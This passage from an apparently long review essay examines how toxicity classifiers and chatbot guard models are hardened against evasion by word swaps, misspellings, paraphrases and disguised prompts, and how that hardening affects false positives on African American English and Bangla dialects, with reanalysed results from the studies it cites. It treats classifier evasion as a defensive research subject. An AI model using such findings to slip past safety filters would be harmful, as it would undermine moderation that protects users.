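For the switched-off heads, another of the paper's tests makes it possible to separate them. Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied the share of toxic comments in the test set. With 10% toxic, disabling RoBERTa's two heads reduced accuracy on ordinary comments by 1.67 points. With 90% toxic, it reduced accuracy by 36.88 points. If t is the loss of accuracy on toxic comments and h is the loss on harmless ones, then

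0.1t + 0.9h = 1.67 and 0.9t + 0.1h = 36.88,

which gives t ≈ 41 and h ≈ −3. Recall fell by about 41 points, and the FPR fell by about 3. The overall cost looked small only because toxic comments are rare in the usual test set.

The same calculation for altered comments shows that disabling the heads restored the correct label for about 97% of the harmless ones and almost none of the toxic ones. For BERT, the figures were about 74% and again almost none. On Jigsaw, this defence therefore did almost nothing against evasion. It made the classifier flag fewer comments, much as a higher threshold would. It would probably also reduce false positives on dialect, but only by letting through far more abuse in every dialect.

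In RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen, however, disabling the heads raised the FPR on ordinary text by about 3 points and recall by 1 or 2. The same method can evidently raise or lower the FPR.

The paper also compares results for the groups that the Jigsaw comments mention. With two heads disabled, BERT's accuracy on altered comments rose by 67.1 points overall, but by only 49.7 points for comments that mention Black people and 57.5 for comments that mention white people. Accuracy rose by 90 points or more for some groups, but those figures come from fewer than 30 comments each. Furniturewala and Zubiaga see these differences as evidence that some groups are more exposed to attacks than others.

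A simpler possible explanation for the lower figure for comments about Black people is that more of them were toxic. Nearly all the errors the method corrects are on harmless comments, so a group's gain depends on how many of the altered comments about it were harmless. Under either explanation, the comparison is based on the people a comment mentions, and a comment about Black people can be in any dialect.

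The researchers also attacked Llama Guard 2, a guard model from 2024 with 1,024 attention heads. Disabling one head raised its accuracy on altered ToxiGen statements from 3.3% to 40.6%. They did not test this change on ordinary text, where it may have caused many more errors.

### Proofs against word swaps

In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested whether training a classifier for certified robustness against word swaps also makes it treat groups more equally. They reasoned that both goals require a classifier to ignore certain words. The groups were again people mentioned in Jigsaw comments, here divided by gender and sexual orientation.

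They used two methods. Interval bound propagation starts from the fact that a classifier represents each word as a list of numbers. The allowed swaps for a word give a lowest and a highest value for each number, and the method carries these ranges through every layer of the network. If a number can lie anywhere between 1 and 2 and the next layer multiplies it by −3, for example, the result lies between −6 and −3. At the end, the ranges give an upper bound on the classifier's loss, meaning its penalty for a wrong answer, under any combination of swaps. Training then minimises

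(1 − λ) · (ordinary loss) + λ · (upper bound on the loss),

where λ sets how much the guarantee counts. The researchers raised it gradually from 0 to 0.8 over the first 40 of 60 passes through the training data.

SAFER, a version of randomised word substitution, randomly swaps words for similar ones during training. It certifies a verdict when the correct label's score under such swaps exceeds the other label's by a large enough margin.

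To compare groups, the researchers added up the differences between each group's FPR and the overall FPR:

disparity = Σ |FPR(group) − FPR(overall)|.

The disparity is a total over all the groups, so with eight groups, for example, a disparity of 0.197 would mean an average difference of about 2.5 percentage points. The table also gives AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. Certified accuracy, also in the table, is the share of comments that the classifier is guaranteed to label correctly whichever allowed swaps are made.

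| Classifier | AUC | False-positive disparity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 0.957 | 0.197 | 27.0% |
| With interval bounds | 0.913 | 0.005 | 93.4% |
| With interval bounds and gender swaps | 0.947 | 0.062 | 91.2% |
| With interval bounds and adversarial debiasing | 0.920 | 0.192 | 90.1% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 0.914 | 0.290 | 95.0% |
| BERT with SAFER | 0.918 | 0.144 | 96.7% |

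Interval bounds almost eliminated the disparity, but AUC fell by 0.044. A bad classifier can also have a small disparity, since one that flagged nothing would have a disparity of zero. Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for how well the classifier performs.

The other results suggest that poor performance doesn't fully explain the smaller disparities. Adding "he" and "she" to the list of swaps brought AUC back to 0.947, and the disparity was still less than a third of its original size. SAFER halved BERT's disparity with no loss of AUC. The network that combined interval bounds with adversarial debiasing had a low AUC but almost as large a disparity as the original.

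However, AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't measure how many comments each classifier flagged. The paper gives no FPR for any group, so readers can't tell whether, for example, comments about gay people were wrongly flagged less often or other comments were wrongly flagged more often. The researchers examined 488 comments that the original network wrongly flagged and the network trained with interval bounds did not, so this training removed at least that many false positives. They don't say how many it added. In the 488 comments, gender words appeared 37 times among the words that most influenced the original network and 23 times among those that most influenced the hardened one. Some drop is expected because the researchers chose comments whose classification had changed.

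The study did not cover dialect or race, and the researchers left race to future work. Its list of swaps omits much of what distinguishes AAE. The entry for "girl" includes "girls", so training covers some changes of inflection. But a list of swaps can't cover a missing word, as in "She tall", and the proof doesn't apply when a word is dropped.

### Proofs that depend on the threshold

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, took a different approach to guarantees. They trained three guard models, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and looked only at the last step, in which the model turns its internal representation x of a text into a score:

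score = σ(w · x + b),

where w and b are fixed numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They ran 10,000 harmful ToxiGen statements through each model and drew a box around the resulting representations. Because σ always increases, the lowest score in the box is easy to find. One sets each coordinate to whichever end of its range lowers the score most, then checks whether that single point is above the threshold.

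Every box failed the test, so no model was guaranteed to flag everything inside. The researchers then fitted a set of overlapping bell curves to the harmful representations instead, and calculated the share of that distribution above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage. They calculated it at two thresholds, one that best balanced the two kinds of error on a test set and one low enough to catch every harmful text in that set.

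The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but readers can calculate them from the precision and recall because its test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen texts.

| Model | Threshold | Certified coverage | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

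BERT reached full coverage only at a threshold where it flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts. A developer who cared only about the certificate would pick that setting over Llama-3.1-8B, which also caught every harmful text in this test but wrongly flagged only three harmless ones. The certificate also applies only to the fitted curves, so it doesn't guarantee that a classifier will catch every harmful statement. Kezins and colleagues found that some of the 10,000 harmful statements scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below even the lowest threshold in the table.

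No one has measured how these thresholds would affect text written in dialect. If harmless African American English scores higher than harmless Standard American English on such a model, the false positive rate for African American English at the low threshold would be above 59%.

### Spelling normalisation

Normalisation changes the text instead of the classifier. Its effect on dialect depends on how accurately the normaliser handles the dialect. If it turns "dey" into "they", the classifier scores an ordinary SAE spelling, and any false positive that the spelling caused should disappear, but if it turns "dey" into "day", the classifier scores the wrong word. Either way, dialect grammar such as "She tall" stays unchanged. Normalisation would also probably do little about the false positives on AAE that Kim and colleagues couldn't reproduce with random typos.

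Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, built a small guard for chatbot prompts in Bangla, which people write in its own script, in Latin letters, in mixtures with English and in regional dialects. The guard keeps the original prompt and adds several normalised versions, one of which replaces common misspellings and colloquial spellings with standard ones. A simple statistical classifier then scores all the versions together. Keeping the original prevents a bad correction from erasing what the person wrote, but it also lets the classifier react to the dialect spelling.

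The guard cut the share of unsafe prompts that got through from 92.7% to 8.8% with TigerLLM-1B, a small Bangla chatbot. Refusals of harmless prompts also rose, and the increase was uneven.

| Form of Bangla | Harmless prompts | Refused with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 | 33.3% |
| Latin letters | 30 | 26.7% |
| Misspelled | 30 | 43.3% |
| Regional dialect | 28 | 60.7% |

This is one of the few comparisons of dialects in research on hardening. Without the guard, TigerLLM-1B refused only 6.7% of harmless dialect prompts, so the guard caused nearly all of the refusals. But the 27-point gap is based on small samples, with refusals for 17 of 28 dialect prompts and 10 of 30 standard Bangla prompts. The dialect prompts also came from a separate dataset of regional hate speech, so they may have been closer to being harmful. Comparing the misspelled prompts with the standard ones is fairer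 because they are versions of the same prompts, and the difference there was three refusals.

The guard's handling of uncertain cases probably increased refusals of harmless prompts. It blocks a prompt when the estimated probability of harm is at least 0.43, but it also holds back any prompt it can't classify with enough confidence, and the experiment counts those as refusals. The classifier alone flagged 20.0% of harmless prompts, while the guarded chatbot refused 39.3% of them. Most of the difference seems to come from uncertain prompts. Hassan and Hossain suggest that the guard is often uncertain about dialect, and they call for better calibration on dialect prompts. Letting uncertain prompts through would also help dialect speakers, but more unsafe prompts would get through.

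The experiment can't show whether normalisation reduced or increased the refusals, because the researchers never ran the guard without the normalised versions. The results for other chatbots, which show 73.3% of harmless dialect prompts refused, add little because the percentages imply only about 15 such prompts for each chatbot.

### Training on every written form

Another option is to leave unusual spellings unchanged and include them in the training data with both harmful and harmless labels. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) did this in *BanglaShield* with 7,172 Bangla prompts. They used software to produce two more versions of each Bangla-script prompt, one in Latin letters and one mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu, and trained one classifier on all three versions. The versions are different ways of writing the same prompt, not different dialects.

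The classifier mislabeled at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in each form. A version trained only on Bangla script had an average F1 of 87.2% in that script but 39.4% in Latin letters, and a version trained only on Latin letters did poorly on Bangla script.

Existing guard models differed in how well they handled Bangla written in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.0% of harmless prompts in Bangla script and 19.8% of the same prompts in Latin letters. IndicGuard, a guard built for Indian languages, flagged fewer harmless prompts in Latin letters (4.7%, down from 10.6%) but missed twice as many unsafe ones. An unfamiliar way of writing the same content can therefore make one guard flag too much and another too little.

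The paper gives no FPR for the new classifier, but its F1 on safe prompts implies about 2.5% in Bangla script and 3.4% in Latin letters. These rates understate the errors on harder prompts, because 576 of the 698 safe test prompts are product complaints that the researchers generated from templates, and the classifier got all of them right in all three forms. Its errors all fall on the other 122, where the FPR works out to roughly 14% in Bangla script and 20% in Latin letters. The product complaints are easy to tell apart from requests for dangerous help, so training on Kabir and colleagues' data did little to help the classifier recognize harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Developers who add dialect text to a training set could make the same mistake by choosing harmless examples that nobody would confuse with abuse.

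## Experiments that harden classifiers against rewording

Rewriting a whole sentence can evade a classifier that handles swapped words and odd spellings well. The two main defenses are to train the classifier to give all paraphrases of a text similar scores, and to train it on difficult examples near the line between harmful and harmless.

No published study of paraphrase training appears to report false positive rates on dialect. Some research on difficult examples is slightly more relevant because it tests reclaimed slurs, identity terms or other languages.

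### Training a guard model on paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) hardened six guard models that screen chatbots' answers. These models score each answer by the probability that it is safe, and flag it if the score is below 0.5. One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, so it would have flagged the second refusal.

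The training has four steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answers prompts from ToxiGen and writes several paraphrases of each answer.
2. The same language model judges whether each paraphrase keeps the meaning, and the program discards those that fail.
3. The guard model scores the remaining versions, and the program computes one target score, t, for the whole set.
4. Training moves the score of every version towards the target.

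For a set of n versions with scores p₁ to pₙ, training minimises the average distance from the target:

(1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − t|.

The training target comes from the guard model's own scores, not from labels marking the answers as harmful or harmless. If the model is wrong about most versions of a sentence, training can make it wrong about the rest.

The obvious target is the mean, but it tended to push scores up. Models trained on it rarely changed their verdicts, partly because they called nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell slightly. Pinneri and Louizos therefore designed a more cautious rule. It converts each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and finds the quartiles Q1, Q2 and Q3. It then measures how lopsided the scores are:

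skew = (Q1 + Q3 − 2·Q2) / (Q3 − Q1).

If a few versions score much higher than the rest, the skew is positive and the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. For a roughly symmetric set, it is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious. The target therefore stays close to most versions' scores in skewed sets.

### Fewer flips, but more flags

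Pinneri and Louizos report that training cut label flips by about 58% on average. That figure is an unweighted mean over three groups of answers, which the guard model scored as confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe. The improvement looks weaker when the answers are split at the threshold of 0.5. The table shows the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict, and accuracy on BeaverTails, a test set of chatbot answers with human labels.

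| Guard model | Flips, answer first scored unsafe | Flips, answer first scored safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
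| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

After training, the models passed fewer paraphrases of answers they scored unsafe, so harmful answers were probably harder to disguise. But five of the six models also became more likely to flag at least one paraphrase of an answer they scored safe.

The accuracy gains also seem to have come with more false positives. The paper reports F1 as well as accuracy, and since the models output a probability of safety, F1 presumably measures how well they find safe answers. If so, the share of the test set that is harmless and correctly passed is

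F1 · (1 − accuracy) / (2 · (1 − F1)).

For Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 rose from 0.748 to 0.756, and this share fell from 40.9% to 39.5%. Out of every 100 answers, the hardened model caught about 3.4 more harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 1.4 more harmless ones. Harmless answers make up roughly half of the test set, so the model's false positive rate rose by about three percentage points. The same calculation gives more false positives for all six models.

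Pinneri and Louizos argue that the higher accuracy shows training changed how the models represent the answers. It may have, but a general drop in safety scores could produce much the same result and, like a stricter threshold, widen the dialect gap.

### Pirate talk and other unseen styles

The test closest to the dialect question used styles that the guard models had not seen in training. A language model rewrote answers as Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. The table shows, for each guard model, the share of answers first scored as confidently safe (0.75 or higher) that had at least one rewritten version score below 0.5.

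| Guard model | Ordinary paraphrases, before training | Unseen styles, before training | Unseen styles, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 6.47% | 10.04% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 13.26% | 17.04% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 18.90% | 26.85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.77% | 49.44% | 30.29% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 9.69% | 3.97% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 11.52% | 10.18% |

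Before training, unusual styles caused far more flips than ordinary paraphrases. Training increased these flips for three models and reduced them for the other three. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains carry over to new styles. That holds for answers first scored as unsafe, where flips fell for all six models. It does not hold for confidently safe answers, which matter more for false positives.

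These percentages are not false positive rates, because an answer that a guard model scores as safe may be harmful, in which case flagging the rewritten version is correct. Each model's own scores also determine which answers count as confidently safe, so the set of answers measured before training differs from the set measured after it.

Another experiment in the paper shows how much such groupings can distort the result. Dividing every log-odds score by the same constant moves the probabilities towards 0.5 without changing any verdict. For ShieldGemma 2B, this alone cut the flip rate in the ambiguous group from 51% to 3%.

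Pirate talk is also a weak substitute for a dialect because it consists largely of stock words such as "matey", while AAE has its own grammar. One published example does use spellings and words found in AAE. It rewords a sexist remark, advising a woman to "stay clear from dat computer science". Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B scored the original remark at 0.94 and this version at 0.90. After training, it scored them at 0.44 and 0.40. The model was about as consistent as before, but it now flagged both. Flagging them is reasonable because the remark is sexist, but the same scores on a harmless remark would be false positives.

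### The mix of paraphrases can decide the verdict

Suppose a guard model scores six wordings of one harmless sentence, some in standard English and some in a dialect. The scores below are invented.

| | Standard wordings | Dialect wordings | Skew | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly standard | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.45, 0.40 | −0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mostly dialect | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.38 | +0.89 | 0.40 |

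If most of the wordings are standard, the low dialect scores are the outliers, so the target is 0.92 and the model learns to accept the dialect wordings. If most are in dialect, the high standard scores are the outliers. The target is then 0.40, and the model learns to flag all six wordings, including the two standard ones it used to accept. The dialect gap on this sentence shrinks to zero in both cases.

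The simple mean would have given targets of 0.75 and 0.59, so the model would have learned to accept the sentence in both cases. But it would also have learned to accept a harmful sentence with the same scores, which is why Pinneri and Louizos rejected the mean.

In practice, the mix depends on whether the original sentences are in standard English or AAE. A language model asked to paraphrase standard English will probably write mostly standard English, so few versions would be in dialect, though training on those few could help dialect speakers. The outcome is less certain if the original is in AAE. The language model in this experiment was told to preserve "meaning and tone", so it might keep the dialect in most versions. A developer could avoid the problem by taking the target for harmless sentences from the standard wordings alone, but would first need to know which sentences are harmless.

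### Who decides that two sentences mean the same

The judge in step 2 determines what the guard model learns to treat as equivalent. Pinneri and Louizos tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting a rating of 4 or more as equivalent. The judge accepted 301 pairs, of which 193 were equivalent, a precision of 64%. Of the 108 pairs it wrongly accepted, 90 were close to the cutoff, with a rating of at least 3. It also rejected 43% of the equivalent pairs.

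The paper's main text gives the judge's precision as over 90%. The judge reached 92% only when the researchers kept its most confident answers. At that setting, it accepted 24 pairs and found 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

Near misses matter for safety because a small change can turn a neutral statement into a hostile one. In one example, the paper pairs "They should go back to their own country" with a formal sentence about people being required to return to their national jurisdictions. Llama Guard 3 8B originally scored the formal version 0.50 and the blunt one 0.02, and training lowered the formal version's score to 0.19. A judge that labels a reclaimed slur as equivalent to the hostile form could spread false positives in the same way.

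If the judge fails to classify an AAE sentence as a paraphrase of its standard version, the pair never reaches the guard model, and training can't teach the model to treat the two alike. The researchers did not test the judge on dialect.

### Examples that people write to fool a classifier

Paraphrase training needs no labels, but human writers can label their texts correctly and target a classifier's known weaknesses. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used human writers over four rounds in *Learning from the Worst*. They began with a classifier trained on 11 existing datasets, including the Davidson and Founta tweets. Twenty trained annotators then wrote texts to fool it, the researchers retrained it on those texts, and the annotators tried to fool the new version.

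From the second round on, half of the new texts were contrast examples, which annotators made by changing a text just enough to reverse its correct label. They could, for instance, replace the group under attack with "the local council" or turn the attack into praise. The four rounds produced 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful. The classifier mislabeled 54.7% of the annotators' texts in the first round and 27.7% in the last.

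The researchers also tested each version on *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short sentences that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote after interviewing staff at 16 organisations, most of which monitor online hate. The set includes 1,165 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" or a post that quotes abuse to condemn it.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the final one. After one round, the classifier caught 91% of the hateful sentences but flagged 33% of the harmless ones, more than the original had. The final version caught 95% and flagged 7%. The first round's texts were 65% hateful and included no contrast examples, while the later rounds were evenly split between hateful and harmless texts and included thousands of contrast examples. The drop in false positives fits the idea that difficult harmless examples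 limit the side effects of hardening, although the rounds also differed in other ways.

The test was not fully independent. In the second round, annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses much like those HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues found no exact copies of HateCheck's sentences in their data, but 21 texts matched once they ignored capital letters and punctuation.

### Reclaimed slurs

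HateCheck includes 81 harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, the part of the test most relevant to AAE. Röttger and colleagues used it to test four classifiers of the time.

| Classifier | Harmless swearing flagged | Reclaimed slurs flagged | Hateful sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson data | 1% | 60% | 76% |
| BERT, Founta data | 0% | 67% | 66% |
| Perspective | 2% | 72% | 90% |
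| SiftNinja | 0% | 81% | 9% |

SiftNinja, a commercial service, missed 91% of the hateful sentences but still flagged most of the reclaimed slurs. Perspective flagged all 19 sentences with the reclaimed form of the n-word. The apparently reassuring result on swearing doesn't conflict with the evidence that toxicity classifiers react to swearing, because these classifiers were used to detect hate speech.

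Vidgen and colleagues don't report their hardened classifier's accuracy on reclaimed slurs. A 7% error rate on 1,165 harmless sentences is about 82 errors, so the classifier could have flagged all 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs and still scored 93%.

The instructions to annotators make this a real concern. They list 12 kinds of harmless text to write, and reclaimed slurs aren't among them. They also list disguised spellings of slurs as a kind of hateful text, and some of the examples are respellings of the reclaimed "-a" form of the n-word. The annotators may not have corrected for this, because 70% identified as white, 20% as Middle Eastern and 10% as having two or more ethnicities.

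Later tests did not always cover reclaimed slurs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) dropped them because most of its languages have no direct equivalent. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two toxicity classifiers on harmless examples of queer slang. One flagged 8% of the examples and the other flagged 31%. Examples with reclaimed slurs received the highest toxicity scores.

Newer language models have not solved this problem either. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and four general-purpose models on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system reliably matched their judgments, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Giving the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their explanations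 more than their verdicts. Most of the systems date from 2024, and the study did not compare them before and after hardening.

### Contrast examples can backfire on real posts

A classifier that does well on short test sentences may still do badly on real posts. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained one BERT classifier on ordinary texts from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset and another on an equal mix of ordinary texts and contrast examples. They tested both on HateCheck and on real tweets that mention identity terms.

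| Test set | FPR, ordinary training | FPR, with contrast examples | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, with contrast examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 65% | 87% |
| Tweets with identity terms | 36% | 43% | 56% | 76% |

Training on contrast examples raised recall and lowered false positives on HateCheck, but on real tweets it raised both. A developer who looked only at HateCheck would have thought that the training reduced false positives in general.

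The kind of edit used to make contrast examples seems to affect the number of false positives. In the HateCheck results, false positives were highest when the edits changed the words most closely tied to hate speech, which are often identity terms. If replacing "black people" with "the local council" turns a hateful text into a harmless one, the classifier can learn that the group's name makes a text hateful. Including other edits, such as adding "not", reduced the false positives.

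This experiment measured bias against identity terms, but contrast examples could create dialect bias in the same way. If annotators rewrote abusive AAE posts as harmless posts in standard English, the classifier could learn to tell them apart by dialect. Writing the harmless versions in AAE as well would prevent this.

### Harmless near-misses in current guard models

Developers of guard models now generate such pairs by machine and in far larger numbers. *HaloGuard 1.0*, which borrows its approach from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, describes a training set of about 1.26 million prompts. Only 35% are harmful, while 48% are harmless but closely resemble a particular kind of harmful request, and 17% are everyday requests.

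The developers divided harm into narrow subcategories and wrote a harmless counterpart for each one. For arson, a harmful prompt might ask how to use an accelerant, while its counterpart asks how fire investigators detect one. The two share a topic and vocabulary, so the classifier has to tell them apart by what the person wants. The developers also applied the same disguises, such as role play, odd spacing and letters replaced by numbers, to both kinds of prompt, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat a disguise as a sign of harm.

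The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven English benchmarks and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The near-misses may not fully explain its performance, because the models in the comparison also differ in design and other training data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar false positive rate for another guard model, 4.0% on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but 9.1% on a set with disguised prompts. None of these results is broken down by dialect.

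HaloGuard's multilingual training is a closer parallel to dialect. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. This is good evidence that altering only harmful examples can make a classifier flag harmless text because of how it is written.

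The developers then translated both harmful and harmless prompts, which helped only in part.

| Language group | FPR | Harmful prompts missed | Harmful share of training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Indian languages and Nepali | 68.5% | 5.8% | 28.7% |
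| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% | 30.1% |

These figures are for the smaller model and come from a different test than the seven English benchmarks, which is why the English FPR is higher. Label imbalance can't explain the worst results, since more than 70% of the training prompts in Indian languages were harmless. The developers blame limited coverage of those languages and recommend, at least for the Indian ones, more and cleaner examples of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding a modest number of harmless AAE prompts might therefore not be enough to close a dialect gap, although AAE is much closer to standard English than Hindi or Thai is.

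The developers also noticed that language models tend to turn slang into polished prose when translating, which could lead a classifier to associate a style with a label. They therefore told the translator to identify the tone of each prompt and keep it. Developers who generate AAE examples would need a similar check. If their harmless examples were more formal than their harmful ones, the classifier could learn to treat casual AAE as a warning sign.

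## Experiments that reduce dialect disparities

Researchers have lowered classifiers' false positive rate (FPR) on AAE tweets by a few percentage points, and accuracy usually fell by about one point or less. In a recent experiment on image prompts, the dialect gap almost disappeared. But none of these studies tested the improved classifiers on text disguised to evade them, so nobody knows whether they had become easier or harder to evade.

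### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Adversarial debiasing is meant to remove information about dialect from a classifier's internal representation of a text, so that its prediction can't depend on dialect. After ordinary training, Xia and colleagues alternated between two steps for ten rounds. They trained an adversary to recognise AAE from the encoder's output, then trained the encoder to prevent this while still predicting toxicity.

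The table shows how often the classifiers labelled harmless AAE tweets offensive or abusive.

| Training data | AAE tweets tested | Ordinary training | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta test set | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett corpus | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | Davidson test set | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Blodgett corpus | 23.7% | 24.3% |

On the Founta data, debiasing cut the false positive rate for dialect tweets by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. The paper doesn't report the false positive rate for other tweets, so the gap between the two groups may have shrunk by more or less than that. The ordinary classifier flagged one tweet complaining about being hungry and "dirty as hell", which the debiased classifier did not flag.

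With the Davidson data, false positives went up. Xia and colleagues point out that the test set had only 49 AAE tweets labelled non-toxic. This can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose slightly on 20,000 tweets from the Blodgett corpus. A more likely problem is that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets toxic, so a classifier can hardly learn those labels without also learning to recognise AAE.

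The method also left much of the dialect information in place. The adversary's accuracy at recognising AAE fell by only about 2 to 10 points, and accuracy on hate speech dropped sharply when training continued for too long.

Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, repeated the experiment with a stronger language model. They also tried a variant that trains everything at once and reverses the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder. They wrote the report in December 2020, but it is sometimes mistaken for newer evidence because it went online in January 2025.

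The first training set had equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets from the Founta data, with each dialect's original mix of labels. Debiasing cut the adversary's accuracy from 83% to below 35% in most cases, but the classifier wrongly labelled AAE tweets abusive about as often as before (8.9% before, 8.7% and 8.9% after). Lowering the adversary's accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee fewer errors on AAE tweets.

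Debiasing worked better when both dialects had the same mix of labels in the training data. Before debiasing, the classifier correctly recognised normal tweets 19.9 points less often in AAE than in white-aligned English. Xia and colleagues' method reduced this gap to 13.5 points, and the variant reduced it to 15.0. But part of the reduction came from more false positives on white-aligned tweets, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers merged the four labels into toxic and non-toxic.

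### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues tested two general approaches to debiasing on the Founta data. Debiased training pairs the classifier with a simple model whose only input is a tweet's probable dialect. The researchers train the two together, so that the simple model accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, and then discard the simple model. Data filtering keeps only a third of the training tweets. One filter, AFLite, drops tweets that simple classifiers label correctly. Another, DataMaps, sorts tweets by how confidently the model predicts their labels during training.

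They compared both with relabelling, assuming that a tweet deserves the same label in either dialect. They gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it rewrite AAE tweets labelled toxic in white-aligned English. If a classifier scored the translation as non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

| Method | FPR on AAE tweets | F1 | Difference in flag rate between Black and white authors |
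|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 92.3% | 5.4 points |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 92.3% | 5.1 points |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 92.2% | 5.0 points |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 91.9% | 4.3 points |
| DataMaps, hardest third | 13.7% | 92.6% | 5.3 points |
| DataMaps, easiest third | 19.5% | 91.9% | 7.8 points |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 91.6% | 3.7 points |

The last column uses tweets from people who had stated their own race. Training on the hardest third lowered the FPR on AAE but barely changed the difference in flag rates between Black and white authors. AFLite narrowed that difference but barely changed the FPR. Only relabelling clearly improved both, and it narrowed the difference without flagging white authors more often. The flag rate for Black authors fell from 12.6% to 10.6%, and the rate for white authors fell slightly.

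Debiased training and filtering probably achieved less than relabelling because they treat the labels as correct. The correlation between AAE and toxic labels was 0.41 in the full data, 0.35 after relabelling and 0.29 in the hardest third of the data. Relabelling produced fewer false positives than the best filter, even though it weakened this correlation less. The small drop in F1 may not be a real loss, since the test labels contain the same mistakes.

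However, the translations changed more than dialect. GPT-3 turned one phrase with a swear word into "Retweet if you like this!", so relabelling may have made the classifier less likely to flag swearing as well as AAE. Three of the authors checked 50 of the new labels and agreed with 84% on average. They warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE, and recommend translations and labels from people who know the dialect.

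Targeting swearing directly had a larger effect but also lowered F1 more. When Zhou and colleagues gave the simple model counts of swear words instead of dialect probabilities, the FPR on tweets with swear words fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but F1 dropped from 92.3% to 85.6%. The resulting classifier was still poor at catching hand-written toxic sentences that contain almost no swearing, but it was better than the original. The improvement is a rare sign that reducing a bias can also make evasion harder. The paper doesn't report that classifier's FPR on AAE.

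### A separate classifier for AAE

Halevy and colleagues added a second classifier, specialised for AAE, to recheck some of the tweets that a general classifier flags. The second classifier determines the final label if the dialect model estimates at least a 60% chance that a flagged tweet is AAE. The researchers trained it first to predict missing words in AAE tweets, then to recognise toxicity using only the AAE tweets in the labelled data.

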